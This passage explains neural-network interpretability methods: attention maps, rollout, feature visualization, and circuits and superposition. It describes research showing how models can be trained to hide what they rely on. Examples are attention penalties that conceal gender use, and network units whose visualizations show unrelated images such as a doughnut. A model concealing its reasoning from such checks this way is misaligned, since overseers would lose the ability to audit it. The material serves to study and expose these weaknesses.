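In the first map, the attention is on the first two words, and in the second, it is on the third. The rest of the network receives 2 in both cases, so the output is the same.

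This shows that different maps can produce the same output, but it doesn't show that the network's own map is wrong. The two maps describe different calculations that happen to give the same result on this text. If the third value rose to 5 and the weights stayed fixed, the first sum would still be 2, but the second would be 5.

Real values are vectors with many entries, so it is harder to find different maps with exactly the same output. But a classifier that separates good reviews from bad ones eventually reduces everything to one number, and a review may have hundreds of words to weight, so many different maps can produce nearly the same output.

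The weights are also hard to interpret because they apply to vectors inside the network, which may no longer represent single words. Most of the networks in the 2019 dispute were LSTMs, which read a text in order and carry information forward. An LSTM that reads in both directions can store information about "waste" in the vector for "time", so a large weight on "time" may reflect the word beside it.

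### The experiments of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the common assumption that words with high attention weights are responsible for the output. They knew of no earlier formal test, and acknowledged that one of them had previously presented attention as an aid to interpretability. They tested networks that classified texts, answered questions and judged whether one sentence followed from another.

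"Attention is not Explanation" first tested whether attention ranked words in the same order as gradients and as the change in output after deleting each word. With an LSTM, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 for long movie reviews, and only 0.08 to 0.13 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. With a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65 on both tasks. This fits the explanation that the LSTM's correlations were low because it mixes information across words before attention weights them.

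"Attention is not Explanation" describes experiments that changed the attention weights of trained networks while keeping everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the output. The researchers also searched for the most different attention map that would change a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For one negative movie review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the new one highlighted "was", but the classifier's output was 0.01 with both. But shifting the weights did change the answer when a hospital record showed that a patient had diabetes, which a few decisive words usually indicated.

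Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim: that the weights show which vectors matter to the attention step itself, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. Their networks sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings. Setting the largest weight to zero usually changed the output more than zeroing a random one, but the network's decision stayed the same for the vast majority of texts.

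Serrano and Smith also removed vectors one after another until the network's decision changed. If attention ranks importance well, removing vectors in order of attention should change the decision after few removals. In 10 of the 16 networks that mixed neighbouring words before the attention step, ordering the vectors by gradients took fewer removals than ordering them by attention for more than half of the test texts. In networks without any mixing, attention generally did as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

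Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but criticised their search for alternative maps. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without training a network to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four other tests, using some of the same classification tasks.

In the first test, they forced the network to weight every position equally. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 for a perfect classifier, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes records but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for news articles. If a network does not need attention for a task, changing its attention weights will have little effect, so some of Jain and Wallace's tasks were poorly suited to testing those weights.

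The second test was to train the same network eight times from different random starting points. For records without diabetes, the maps varied considerably from run to run, which made the large differences Jain and Wallace had found for those records less surprising.

For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete network to imitate the original's predictions while producing attention maps as different as possible from the original's. This worked for long movie reviews, where the new network's F1 score was 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, and the maps differed by 0.615 out of a possible 0.693. For diabetes, the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.690 when the maps differed by a similar amount.

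The fourth test gave the weights to a simple network that processed each word on its own. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Single sentences from reviews | Long movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
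| Imitating LSTM with different maps | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network most on three of the four tasks and were practically tied for best on the fourth, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. But a second network's success does not show that the first network relied on those words. The results on long movie reviews also partly support critics of attention maps. The imitating network classified the reviews as well as the original did, and it actually used its own weights. Yet those weights were poor guides to the important words, so a map from an accurate network isn't necessarily informative.

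### What the two sides meant by explanation

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace used "explanation" to mean a faithful explanation, one in which the highlighted words are responsible for the output. They also expected a good explanation to be nearly unique, so that very different attention weights should lead to a different output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention could provide *an* explanation without providing the only one. They also noted that some researchers use "explanation" to mean any plausible account of a decision. By that definition, finding a second account does not discredit the first, and researchers would have to ask people how convincing each one is. Jain and Wallace had not done this because they were not studying plausibility.

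Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed with Jain and Wallace on much of the evidence. They confirmed that very different maps can accompany nearly the same predictions in some tasks, and advised caution to anyone seeking "one true, faithful interpretation". Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients don't provide a correct answer to compare against, that a trained network might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights, and that a prediction may have several valid explanations. Neither paper gives a developer good reason to trust a map, without further testing, to show which words led to an output.

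All three papers studied text classification with fairly simple networks, and none tested transformers. Attention matters much more in translation. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, found that equal attention weights reduced an English-to-German BLEU score from 24.4 to 18.5. The weak results for classifiers may not carry over to tasks that depend heavily on attention.

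### Networks trained to hide what they use

Researchers had already used attention to check whether classifiers that predict people's occupations were relying on gender. Pruthi and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could defeat such a check. They added a penalty during training:

penalty = −λ × log(1 − total weight on the forbidden words)

The penalty is zero if gendered words such as "she" and "Mr" receive no weight, about 0.69λ if they receive half the weight, and about 4.6λ if they receive 99%. The network can avoid the penalty by ignoring those words or by continuing to use them in a way the weights do not show.

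One task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using short biographies, and gender was a useful clue in the training data. In an LSTM, the share of attention on gendered words fell from 50.3% to 0.08%, but accuracy stayed at 96.4%, whereas removing those words from the biographies had reduced it to 93.3%. BERT's share, averaged over its heads, fell from 13.9% to 0.01% with no loss of accuracy.

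A second task made the hidden dependence clearer, because the pronouns in each biography determined the correct label. The LSTM still labeled over 99% of biographies correctly after Pruthi and colleagues set the attention weights on the pronouns to zero, since it had already copied the information to nearby positions. A simpler network could not move information between words, so it made the pronoun vectors longer, and a tiny weight multiplied by a long vector still had an effect. The method did not work on a task that mixed movie reviews with irrelevant sentences, where the LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61% when the penalty pushed its attention away from the review.

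Three graduate students then looked at attention maps for the occupation task. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the ordinary maps and none when they saw the manipulated ones, although the network still used gender. They rated how well the highlighted words captured the reasons for the network's predictions at 3.00 out of 4 for the ordinary maps and 2.67 for the manipulated ones. The sample was very small, but the students' answers agreed almost perfectly. Like the experiment that fooled LIME and SHAP, this one provides little evidence about networks trained without intent to deceive.

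### Better measures and the case for gradients

The longer vectors in Pruthi and colleagues' simple network point to an error that also affects ordinary maps. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring how much each word actually adds to the sum:

contribution of word j = ‖αⱼ f(xⱼ)‖

where αⱼ is the weight, f(xⱼ) is the vector that the head multiplies by it, and the bars mean length. A word with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08. A word with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.4, five times as much, although a map of the weights would make it look less important.

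Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's separator marker received large attention weights but had short vectors, so it contributed little, as Clark and colleagues had suspected. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but not noticeably smaller weights. An ordinary attention map shows only the weights, so it misses this difference in vector length.

Attention rollout corrects for a different omission, the mixing of words from layer to layer. If word A takes 50% of its information from word B in the second layer, and B took 40% of its information from word C in the first, then C reaches A through B with a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Rollout adds up all such paths by multiplying the layers' tables of weights:

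R = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁, with Â = ½(A + I)

Attention rollout combines each layer's attention, averaged over its heads, with the information that each word keeps from the previous layer. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, found that rollout agreed better than raw attention with gradients and with tests that blank out words. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objected that these comparisons all came from the same network and left out rival attribution methods. Its own method combined attention with gradients and relevance scores to give a separate map for each possible label. The survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) points out that rollout assumes layers simply blend words in proportion to the attention weights. Rollout therefore ignores the vector lengths that Kobayashi and colleagues measured.

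Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why researchers were trying to repair attention maps. The goal in most papers in the dispute was to show a developer which input words mattered to a prediction. Gradients and other attribution methods were designed for this and follow the whole calculation from input to output, while an attention weight describes only one step. Researchers were even judging attention by how well it matched gradients, so it was unclear why they did not use gradients directly.

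Convenience was a weak defence of attention maps, because a programmer can compute a gradient with one line of code and one extra pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova cited evidence that attribution methods matched words between languages better than attention did, even though translation was where attention maps had their first success. They acknowledged that attribution methods also have failures, as the tests on images had shown, and that no list of word scores can fully explain a deep network. They still considered attention worth studying to learn what individual heads do.

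### How researchers use the maps now

Attention maps remained in use after the dispute. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) describes inspecting the weights by hand as a common way to evaluate a model, but warns readers to be extremely careful about drawing conclusions. *AttentionViz* (2023) introduced another interactive tool for exploring attention heads in language and image models.

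Attention maps also returned in research on circuits, which studies how parts of a network work together. They became part of the evidence for induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) observe that this research still presents attention patterns as maps of the important inputs, but more often supports them with causal tests. For example, a researcher might see on a map that a head links two words, then alter that head and check whether the output changes. This provides causal evidence, which Vig's doctor-and-nurse example lacked. Wiegreffe also co-wrote the 2019 defence of attention.

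Two papers from 2026 use attention and state limits on what it shows, though they can't establish how common this practice is. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still relies on rollout, but specifies that words such as "influence" and "information flow" refer only to what rollout calculates, not to the exact changes inside the network.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to, and concluded that attention did not separate failures from successes. In the failures it examined, the forbidden word received an average attention weight of 0.011, compared with 0.006 for the words "Do not". When models obeyed, the figures were almost the same, at 0.012 and 0.006. A map of one failure, viewed alone, could easily have suggested that the model broke the instruction because it gave more weight to the forbidden word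 than to the prohibition. The paper cautioned that attention weights show where information is routed, not whether the model uses it.

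## Feature visualization and the neurons it made famous

Heatmaps and attention maps describe how a network handled one input, while feature visualization aims to show what a neuron responds to in general. The technique, also called activation maximization, starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation as far as possible. Researchers take the finished image as a picture of what the neuron detects.

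*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the idea to neuroscience, where researchers study a brain cell by finding the stimuli that make it fire most strongly. With an artificial neuron, researchers don't need trial and error, because the gradient shows how to change each pixel to increase the neuron's activation. Most published images are made to activate a channel, one of the grids of neurons that Grad-CAM also uses.

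### Noise, penalties and the finished picture

The computer searches for the image

x* = argmax over x of [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the activation for image x, R(x) is a penalty that is larger for less natural images, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The search uses gradient ascent, in small steps of size η:

new x = x + η × gradient of [a(x) − λR(x)]

Feature visualization uses a gradient to change an image's pixels, then repeats the calculation hundreds or thousands of times. A gradient heatmap uses the same kind of gradient to colour a photograph.

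The penalty is necessary because training only teaches a classifier to tell labels apart, as Fleuret explains in the lecture *Optimizing inputs*, so an image can score very high without looking realistic. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found in *Feature Visualization* that optimizing without any constraint produces mostly noise and fine repetitive patterns, which activate the neuron strongly but don't occur in real photographs. They thought this was partly because layers that skip or pool neighbouring positions leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

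A penalty that removes noise can also remove part of what the neuron detects. Suppose a neuron detects an edge between two neighbouring pixels by computing a = x₁ − x₂, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The penalty is R = (x₁ − x₂)², which discourages sudden changes in brightness. If the search starts from two mid-grey pixels, it ends at a different image for each value of λ:

| λ | Finished image (x₁, x₂) | Appearance |
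|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | White beside black |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | Light grey beside dark grey |
| 5 | (0.55, 0.45) | Almost uniform grey |

The neuron is the same in all three cases, but the strongest penalty almost hides the edge. Olah and colleagues noted that real penalties on fine detail have this side effect.

The computer can also suppress noise by shifting, rotating or resizing the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Another method is to search only among images generated by a second network trained on real pictures. This gives the most realistic results, but viewers may not be able to tell which of the two networks produced a given detail.

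The way the computer stores the image matters too. Olah and colleagues described the image as a sum of coarse and fine waves instead of adjusting pixels directly, and separated colours that usually vary together. The image with the highest activation stays the same, but the search usually stops before reaching it, and the change affects where it stops. They thought the new images looked much better, but could not tell whether the change only made the search faster or also steered it toward smoother images.

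The look of the images guided several choices in their method. Their final recipe ran for 2,560 steps, and each step randomly shifted, rotated and resized the image by a small amount. To picture a whole label, they raised its raw score rather than its probability because this produced images with "better visual quality".

### The cat's face and DeepDream

According to the timeline in "Feature Visualization", Erhan and colleagues introduced the technique in a 2009 report from the University of Montreal and did very little to make the images look natural. The technique reached a wider public in 2012, when newspapers printed a blurry image of a cat's face that Google researchers had computed. They had trained a network on unlabeled still images from YouTube videos and found a neuron that responded strongly to cats' faces.

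DeepDream became far better known. Miller, in *DeepDream*, dates the Google engineer Alexander Mordvintsev's idea to the early hours of May 18, 2015. A month later, *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) presented two kinds of image. To make the first kind, the researchers started from noise and changed it to raise the network's score for a label such as "banana". The images for "dumbbell" included muscular arms, and the researchers suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The post reports no test of this explanation, such as showing the network photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor.

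For the second kind, they started from an ordinary photograph and strengthened whatever a chosen layer had already detected in it, by changing the image to raise the sum of the squares of the layer's activations. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, each step makes it look more like one, so the bird neurons activate more strongly and have more influence on the next step. Their network had been trained mostly on images of animals, so animals appeared in the clouds. The finished image shows patterns the layer can detect, but greatly exaggerates how strongly the layer detected them in the original photograph.

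Google released the code on July 1, two weeks after the first post. *DeepDream* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) reports that programmers and artists had sent many questions about how to make the images. The free code can't have caused this interest, since nobody outside Google had it yet. This is unusually good evidence that pictures attracted people to an interpretability tool. But these people wanted to make their own pictures, and *DeepDream* doesn't show that researchers began using the technique to explain networks.

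The Deep Visualization Toolbox, which Yosinski, Clune and colleagues released the same summer, was better suited to research. The free program ran a network on live webcam video and displayed its activations. It also showed images computed to activate a chosen channel, along with the real photographs that activated it most. One channel responded to faces, although the network had no label for faces. Users could test this by moving in front of the camera and watching whether the activation moved with them.

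### Distill

*Distill* was an online machine learning journal that published many of the best-known articles on feature visualization. In the journal, Carter and Olah (2017) announced its launch on March 20, 2017, with support from OpenAI, DeepMind, YC Research and others. Nielsen (2017), also in *Distill*, described the ideal article as an interactive page that combined explanation, code and data and let readers work directly with a model.

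Three Distill articles did most to develop the technique:

- "Feature Visualization" (2017) came with images for every channel of GoogLeNet, a classifier also known as Inception V1. The images progress from edges in the early layers to textures, patterns and parts of objects.
- Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, presented an article that combined the images with other methods. Google also released Lucid, a free software library, and notebooks that let readers reproduce the images in a browser by clicking a button.
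- *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) addressed the problem that displays of a network's activations usually cover only one photograph. It arranged computed images on a map to give an overview of what a layer responds to.

Google promoted feature visualization more confidently than Olah and colleagues' article did. In its blog post *Feature Visualization* (2017), Google Research wrote that it could visualize what every neuron in GoogLeNet detects. Olah and colleagues had concluded that the technique would never give "a completely satisfactory understanding" by itself.

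Distill ran its articles like software projects. Each had its own GitHub repository, where reviewers posted their comments. Authors could share a working draft with colleagues at a password-protected address, and readers could propose corrections after publication. Editors helped authors with diagrams and writing, which could take 20 to 80 hours per article. Because the community was small, the journal often needed outside editors to avoid conflicts of interest. Ian Goodfellow, a member of its steering committee, handled the review of "Feature Visualization", whose lead author, Chris Olah, had helped launch Distill.

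By August 2018, Distill (2018) had published 12 papers and counted more than a million readers. Over 6,000 of them had opened a notebook, where they could run the methods immediately. That was about 3% of those who had viewed the articles with notebook links. Distill offered striking pictures, free code and Google's prestige at the same time, so its success can't show which of them persuaded researchers.

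On July 2, 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus that it might extend indefinitely. Its volunteer editors were burnt out. They also found it hard to mentor authors whose work they might have to reject, and critics objected that editors published their own articles in the journal. The editors no longer believed that a journal made universities take interactive articles more seriously. They thought the main obstacle was that such articles take effort and a rare mix of scientific and design skills. They mentioned no doubts about feature visualization, although the first careful tests with people had appeared nine months earlier.

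### Computed images and real photographs

The simplest alternative to a computed image is to run the network on a large collection of photographs and pick those that activate the neuron most. Olah and colleagues argued that computed images have the advantage of separating what causes a neuron to respond from what merely occurs alongside it. Dog eyes usually appear with dog faces, for example, so photographs may not show which of the two a neuron detects.

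Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared computed images with real photographs. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel of GoogLeNet and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with computed images and 92% with real photographs. When they answered correctly, they were also an average of 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any examples, they did little better than guessing.

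Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that people did better with them. In a second experiment with 23 people, the difference was larger, with scores of 72% for feature visualizations and 91% for photographs. People familiar with this type of network did no better than others. Participants also did not do significantly better on channels chosen because their images were easy to interpret, so careful selection of examples doesn't seem to have made the technique look much more useful than it is.

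Real photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the two new images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that the purpose is to explain how networks handle real images, which is a good answer. The percentages are still a best case, because participants always chose between one of the photographs that activated the channel most and one of those that activated it least.

A second test looked directly at whether people could identify causes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, covered either of two parts of a photograph with a square and asked which version would still activate the channel more strongly. They assigned groups of Mechanical Turk workers to different kinds of example:

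| Examples shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Computed images | 68% |
| Real photographs, partly blurred photographs, or a mix of real and computed images | 66% to 67% |

The computed images helped, but not significantly more than the alternatives, so the test provided no evidence of the advantage Olah and colleagues had claimed for them.

Comparing computed images with the photographs that most activate a network is one of the cleaner ways to judge whether appearance influenced adoption. Anyone who can run the network can find those photographs without tuning a penalty, and they helped people at least as much as the computed images did. Still, the computed images came to represent the technique. Their looks probably contributed, but researchers had other reasons to use them. For instance, a computer can make an image for two neurons at once, while a collection may contain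 no suitable photograph. Many researchers also showed both kinds side by side.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first test to nine networks and 767 channels or other units, with more than 1,900 participants. Real photographs helped participants more than computed images did for every network, and led to correct answers about 80% of the time. The researchers noted that others had refined the technique mostly on GoogLeNet to get the best-looking pictures, so it may suit newer networks less well. But photographs had also done better on GoogLeNet itself.

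For two of the networks, the researchers replaced the most extreme photographs that participants chose between with slightly less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy with computed images fell almost to chance, and accuracy with real photographs also dropped sharply. People who have seen what activates a neuron most, in either kind of image, therefore know much less about its ordinary behaviour than the first results suggested.

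### When the best image is misleading

An example from the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, which Leavitt and Morcos retell, shows how a correctly computed image can mislead. Imagine a neuron that detects random noise, the kind that looks like static on an old television. Its activation depends on how probable an image is if each pixel varies around mid-grey according to a bell curve:

a(x) = −½ × (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

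where each xᵢ is a pixel's distance from mid-grey. The highest possible activation is 0, when every pixel is exactly mid-grey, so feature visualization produces a plain grey square. But a real noise image with 10,000 pixels has an activation of about −5,000 if the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, and it almost never looks grey. As *Gaussian Distributions are Soap Bubbles*, Huszár's 2017 post, warns, the most probable point may look nothing like a typical sample. Someone who saw only the grey square would not guess that the neuron detects static.

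Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose computed images were unrelated to how their neurons responded to photographs. In one example, they added a neuron, A, that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a doughnut. It relies on three others:

- D, which responds to doughnuts
- F, which responds to feathers
- E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a computed image

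In simplified form, with k as a very large number, the added neurons calculate

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

If D is 2, F is 7 and k is 1,000, the results are:

| Input | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Image during the search | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Unit A's activation matches the feather neuron's on photographs, but it matches the doughnut neuron's while gradient ascent searches for the image that most activates A, so the search produces an image of a doughnut.

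Geirhos and colleagues manipulated the feature visualizations of every neuron in GoogLeNet's last layer and could even make them show the Mona Lisa. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method gave all 512 channels in one layer of another network nearly the same image, with no change in accuracy. This method works because computed images activate neurons much more strongly than photographs do, so an added channel can stay inactive until the activation exceeds anything a photograph causes.

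Like the attack on LIME and SHAP, these manipulations need a dishonest developer, but they also raised the question of whether ordinary networks handle computed images differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues made computed images for the labels of an unaltered GoogLeNet and compared each layer's responses to them with its responses to photographs. On their scale, 1 meant as similar as two photographs with the same label, such as two cats, and 0 meant as similar as two photographs with different labels. The similarity between computed images and photographs with the same label was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

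The evidence from Geirhos and colleagues is too narrow to support their conclusion that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. It covers one network and images made for its final labels. Their measure also compares all the activations in a layer, including many that may have nothing to do with the label. A synthetic image of a cat could activate the few neurons that matter most for "cat" and still get a low score. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a recognisable synthetic image of a cat activates the same neurons as a photograph of one.

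They also proved a limit on what the most and least activating images can reveal. Suppose two neurons both have their lowest activation, 0, for a black image and their highest, 10, for a white one. The first might stay near 0 until the image is almost white, while the second jumps to nearly 10 as soon as the image is slightly lighter than black. Feature visualization gives the same two images for both neurons, but for a mid-grey image the first neuron's activation is near 0 and the second's is near 10. The safest prediction from those two images is 5, which is wrong by about 5 for either neuron.

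By this theorem, no prediction method for neural networks in general can guarantee an error smaller than half the range between the lowest and highest activation, which this guess already guarantees. That is true even if the activation is known never to fall as the inputs rise. Geirhos and colleagues found that a full guarantee was possible only for very simple functions among the kinds they examined, such as a straight line with a single input. Like the theorem about attribution methods, this one covers the worst case, and Borowski's participants did much better than guessing when they had computed images.

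### Pictures as hypotheses

Supporters of feature visualization can accept most of these results if they use the images to suggest hypotheses and then test them. Olah and colleagues did this with a GoogLeNet channel whose first image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. They then generated a varied set of images that also activated the channel. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the channel responded mainly to fur. The photographs that activated it most strongly were broadly consistent with this guess. They included a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur, which would have been hard to predict from the first image.

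Researchers can also check whether the weights connecting a neuron to earlier ones fit the hypothesis, as the Circuits articles did from 2020. Geirhos and colleagues considered feature visualizations suitable for exploration but not for confirming a claim, and advised researchers always to combine them with other methods, such as real photographs. They cautioned that a dishonest developer can manipulate the choice of photographs too.

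The tests with people don't show how useful the images are for forming hypotheses. Participants had to make quick predictions, while a researcher may spend days investigating one neuron and needs only a few good ideas. It's plausible that the images help with this, but the idea is largely untested, because none of these studies measured whether researchers form better hypotheses with computed images than with photographs alone.

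A neuron can matter little to a network's performance even when researchers have correctly identified what activates it. Leavitt and Morcos discuss a famous "sentiment neuron", which tracked whether a text was positive or negative in a network trained to predict text. When other researchers removed the neuron, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. In separate experiments, Leavitt and Morcos trained image classifiers so that their neurons responded less selectively to particular labels, and some of these networks became more accurate. These results concern selectivity for whole labels, so they don't rule out an important role for a neuron that detects curves or fur.

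### Where researchers use it now

In 2025 and 2026, feature visualization is mainly a supporting tool in research on vision models. Researchers compute images for single channels and for combinations of neurons that newer methods, such as sparse autoencoders, identify. Neuroscientists also use the technique. They can compute an image from a network that imitates a brain cell, then test it directly by showing it to the animal the cell belongs to and recording whether the cell fires.

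Feature visualization is less suitable for language models, which now receive most of the attention in interpretability. Gradient ascent makes small changes to the input, such as brightening a pixel slightly, but a word can't be changed gradually into another word, so the process tends to end at a mixture that matches no actual text. Researchers usually collect the real passages that most activate a neuron or feature instead. These passages are the text equivalent of the photographs that Borowski and colleagues used as a baseline.

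## Circuits and the evidence for superposition

Chris Olah, lead author of "Feature Visualization", coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish a new kind of research from work on heatmaps. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the term first appeared in Distill's Circuits articles, which a group at OpenAI published between March 2020 and April 2021. By then, the randomization test and similar checks had made many researchers wary of heatmaps.

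Circuit researchers try to use a network's weights to work out how a few of its connected parts carry out one task. *Zoom In* (2020), the first of the Circuits articles, describes a neuron that detects cars in InceptionV1, an image classifier also called GoogLeNet. Neurons that detect windows raise its activation when they fire in the upper part of its view, and neurons that detect wheels raise it when they fire in the lower part. The weights suggest how the network recognizes a car from its parts, and anyone who downloads the network can check them.

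Some of the group later moved to Anthropic, where they compared their goal to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Researchers soon used the term "mechanistic interpretability" more loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that some reserve it for studies that establish causes inside a network, while others apply it to any study of a network's internals. It can also mean research by members of one community, or all interpretability research.

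Some researchers want an even stricter definition, under which an explanation must follow the whole path from input to output. That would exclude most of the early work, including the work on induction heads, one of the best-known circuits in language models. Given the text "ABABA", some attention heads locate an earlier "A" and others attend to the letter after it, which helps the model predict "B". This account doesn't explain how the model detects the repeating pattern or how attending to "B" leads it to predict "B". Meanwhile, researchers who call their work mechanistic have started using gradient-based attribution again, the approach Olah wanted to distinguish mechanistic work from.

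### A second community

Interpreting circuits was a new idea in image research, but much less so in language research. Language-processing researchers had held an interpretability workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, and their main conference added a track on the subject in 2020. They had already linked single neurons to sentiment and grammar, and had often checked these links by altering the neurons.

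They had also run into problems with probes, one of their main tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that many probes without proper controls seemed to extract more information from random word vectors than from trained ones. Researchers responded with baselines and simpler probes, much as others did when heatmaps failed the randomization test.

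The Circuits group switched to language models in 2021. Most of the researchers who followed came from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning. Many of them feared that language models could threaten humanity's survival and hoped that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their research on blogs, in chat groups, at invitation-only workshops and on two forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. A few argued against publishing at all, because the findings might help others build dangerous systems sooner.

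As a result, the two communities often didn't read each other's work. Popular guides for newcomers started their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022, years after the older group began publishing. In 2023, the language researcher Jacob Andreas joked that it was again the time of year "when we reinvent probing". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that one paper ignored about five years of research, including better baselines.

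The newer community had money and energy, though. Charities in the effective altruism movement gave millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability, and a training programme called MATS brought in people from other fields. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest, half-jokingly, that the older community adopted the label because students need advisors, funders need grant recipients and "there is free pizza". Both come from the older community, and some of their evidence is social media posts. Still, their history gives good reason to think that funding and fear about AI did a lot to spread circuit research, whatever its pictures were like.

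### The cat-and-car neuron

Researchers can read a circuit from its weights only if they know what its neurons mean. In InceptionV1, one neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If a later neuron has a large weight from this one, the weight alone doesn't show whether the later neuron uses the response to cats, to cars or to both. Almost all the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 seemed to be polysemantic.

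*Zoom In* offered an explanation based on another circuit, which Olah and Nick Cammarata had found in 2019. One layer contained a neuron for cars, but in the next layer the car feature seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and Cammarata concluded that the network was storing the car feature as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it, and they called this superposition.

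Superposition is one possible cause of the polysemanticity that researchers observe in neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as a network representing more features than its activations have dimensions. A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a cat sets two neurons to (1, 1) and a car sets them to (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both cats and cars, but there are only two features for two neurons, and the network can separate them perfectly by adding or subtracting the activations.

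### Three features in two dimensions

With three features and only two numbers to store them in, some overlap is unavoidable. One solution is to give each feature a direction, an arrow of length 1, and space the arrows 120 degrees apart:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores an input as a pair of numbers, the sum of the active features' arrows. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of this sum with that feature's arrow and applies a ReLU. The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the other two it is −0.5.

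| Active features | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The model reconstructs a single active feature perfectly because the ReLU removes the interference. When two features are active, it reconstructs each at half strength, and when three are active, they cancel out.

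Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. The alternative is to give two features a number each and drop the third. Suppose that each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the others, and that the error is the sum of the squared differences between the true and recovered values. Dropping a feature costs p on average. The overlapping arrows cost 0.5 when exactly two features are active and 3 when all three are, so their average cost is

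0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

| Probability p | Average error, third feature dropped | Average error, arrows at 120 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00015 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0165 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5625 |

So overlap is much better for rare features and slightly worse for features that are active half the time. It also produces polysemanticity, since the first stored number changes whenever any of the three features is active.

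### What the toy networks showed

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can learn such arrangements in training. Their networks compress a list of n features, x, into m numbers, h, and then try to recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared errors, with each feature weighted by its importance, Iᵢ:

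L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

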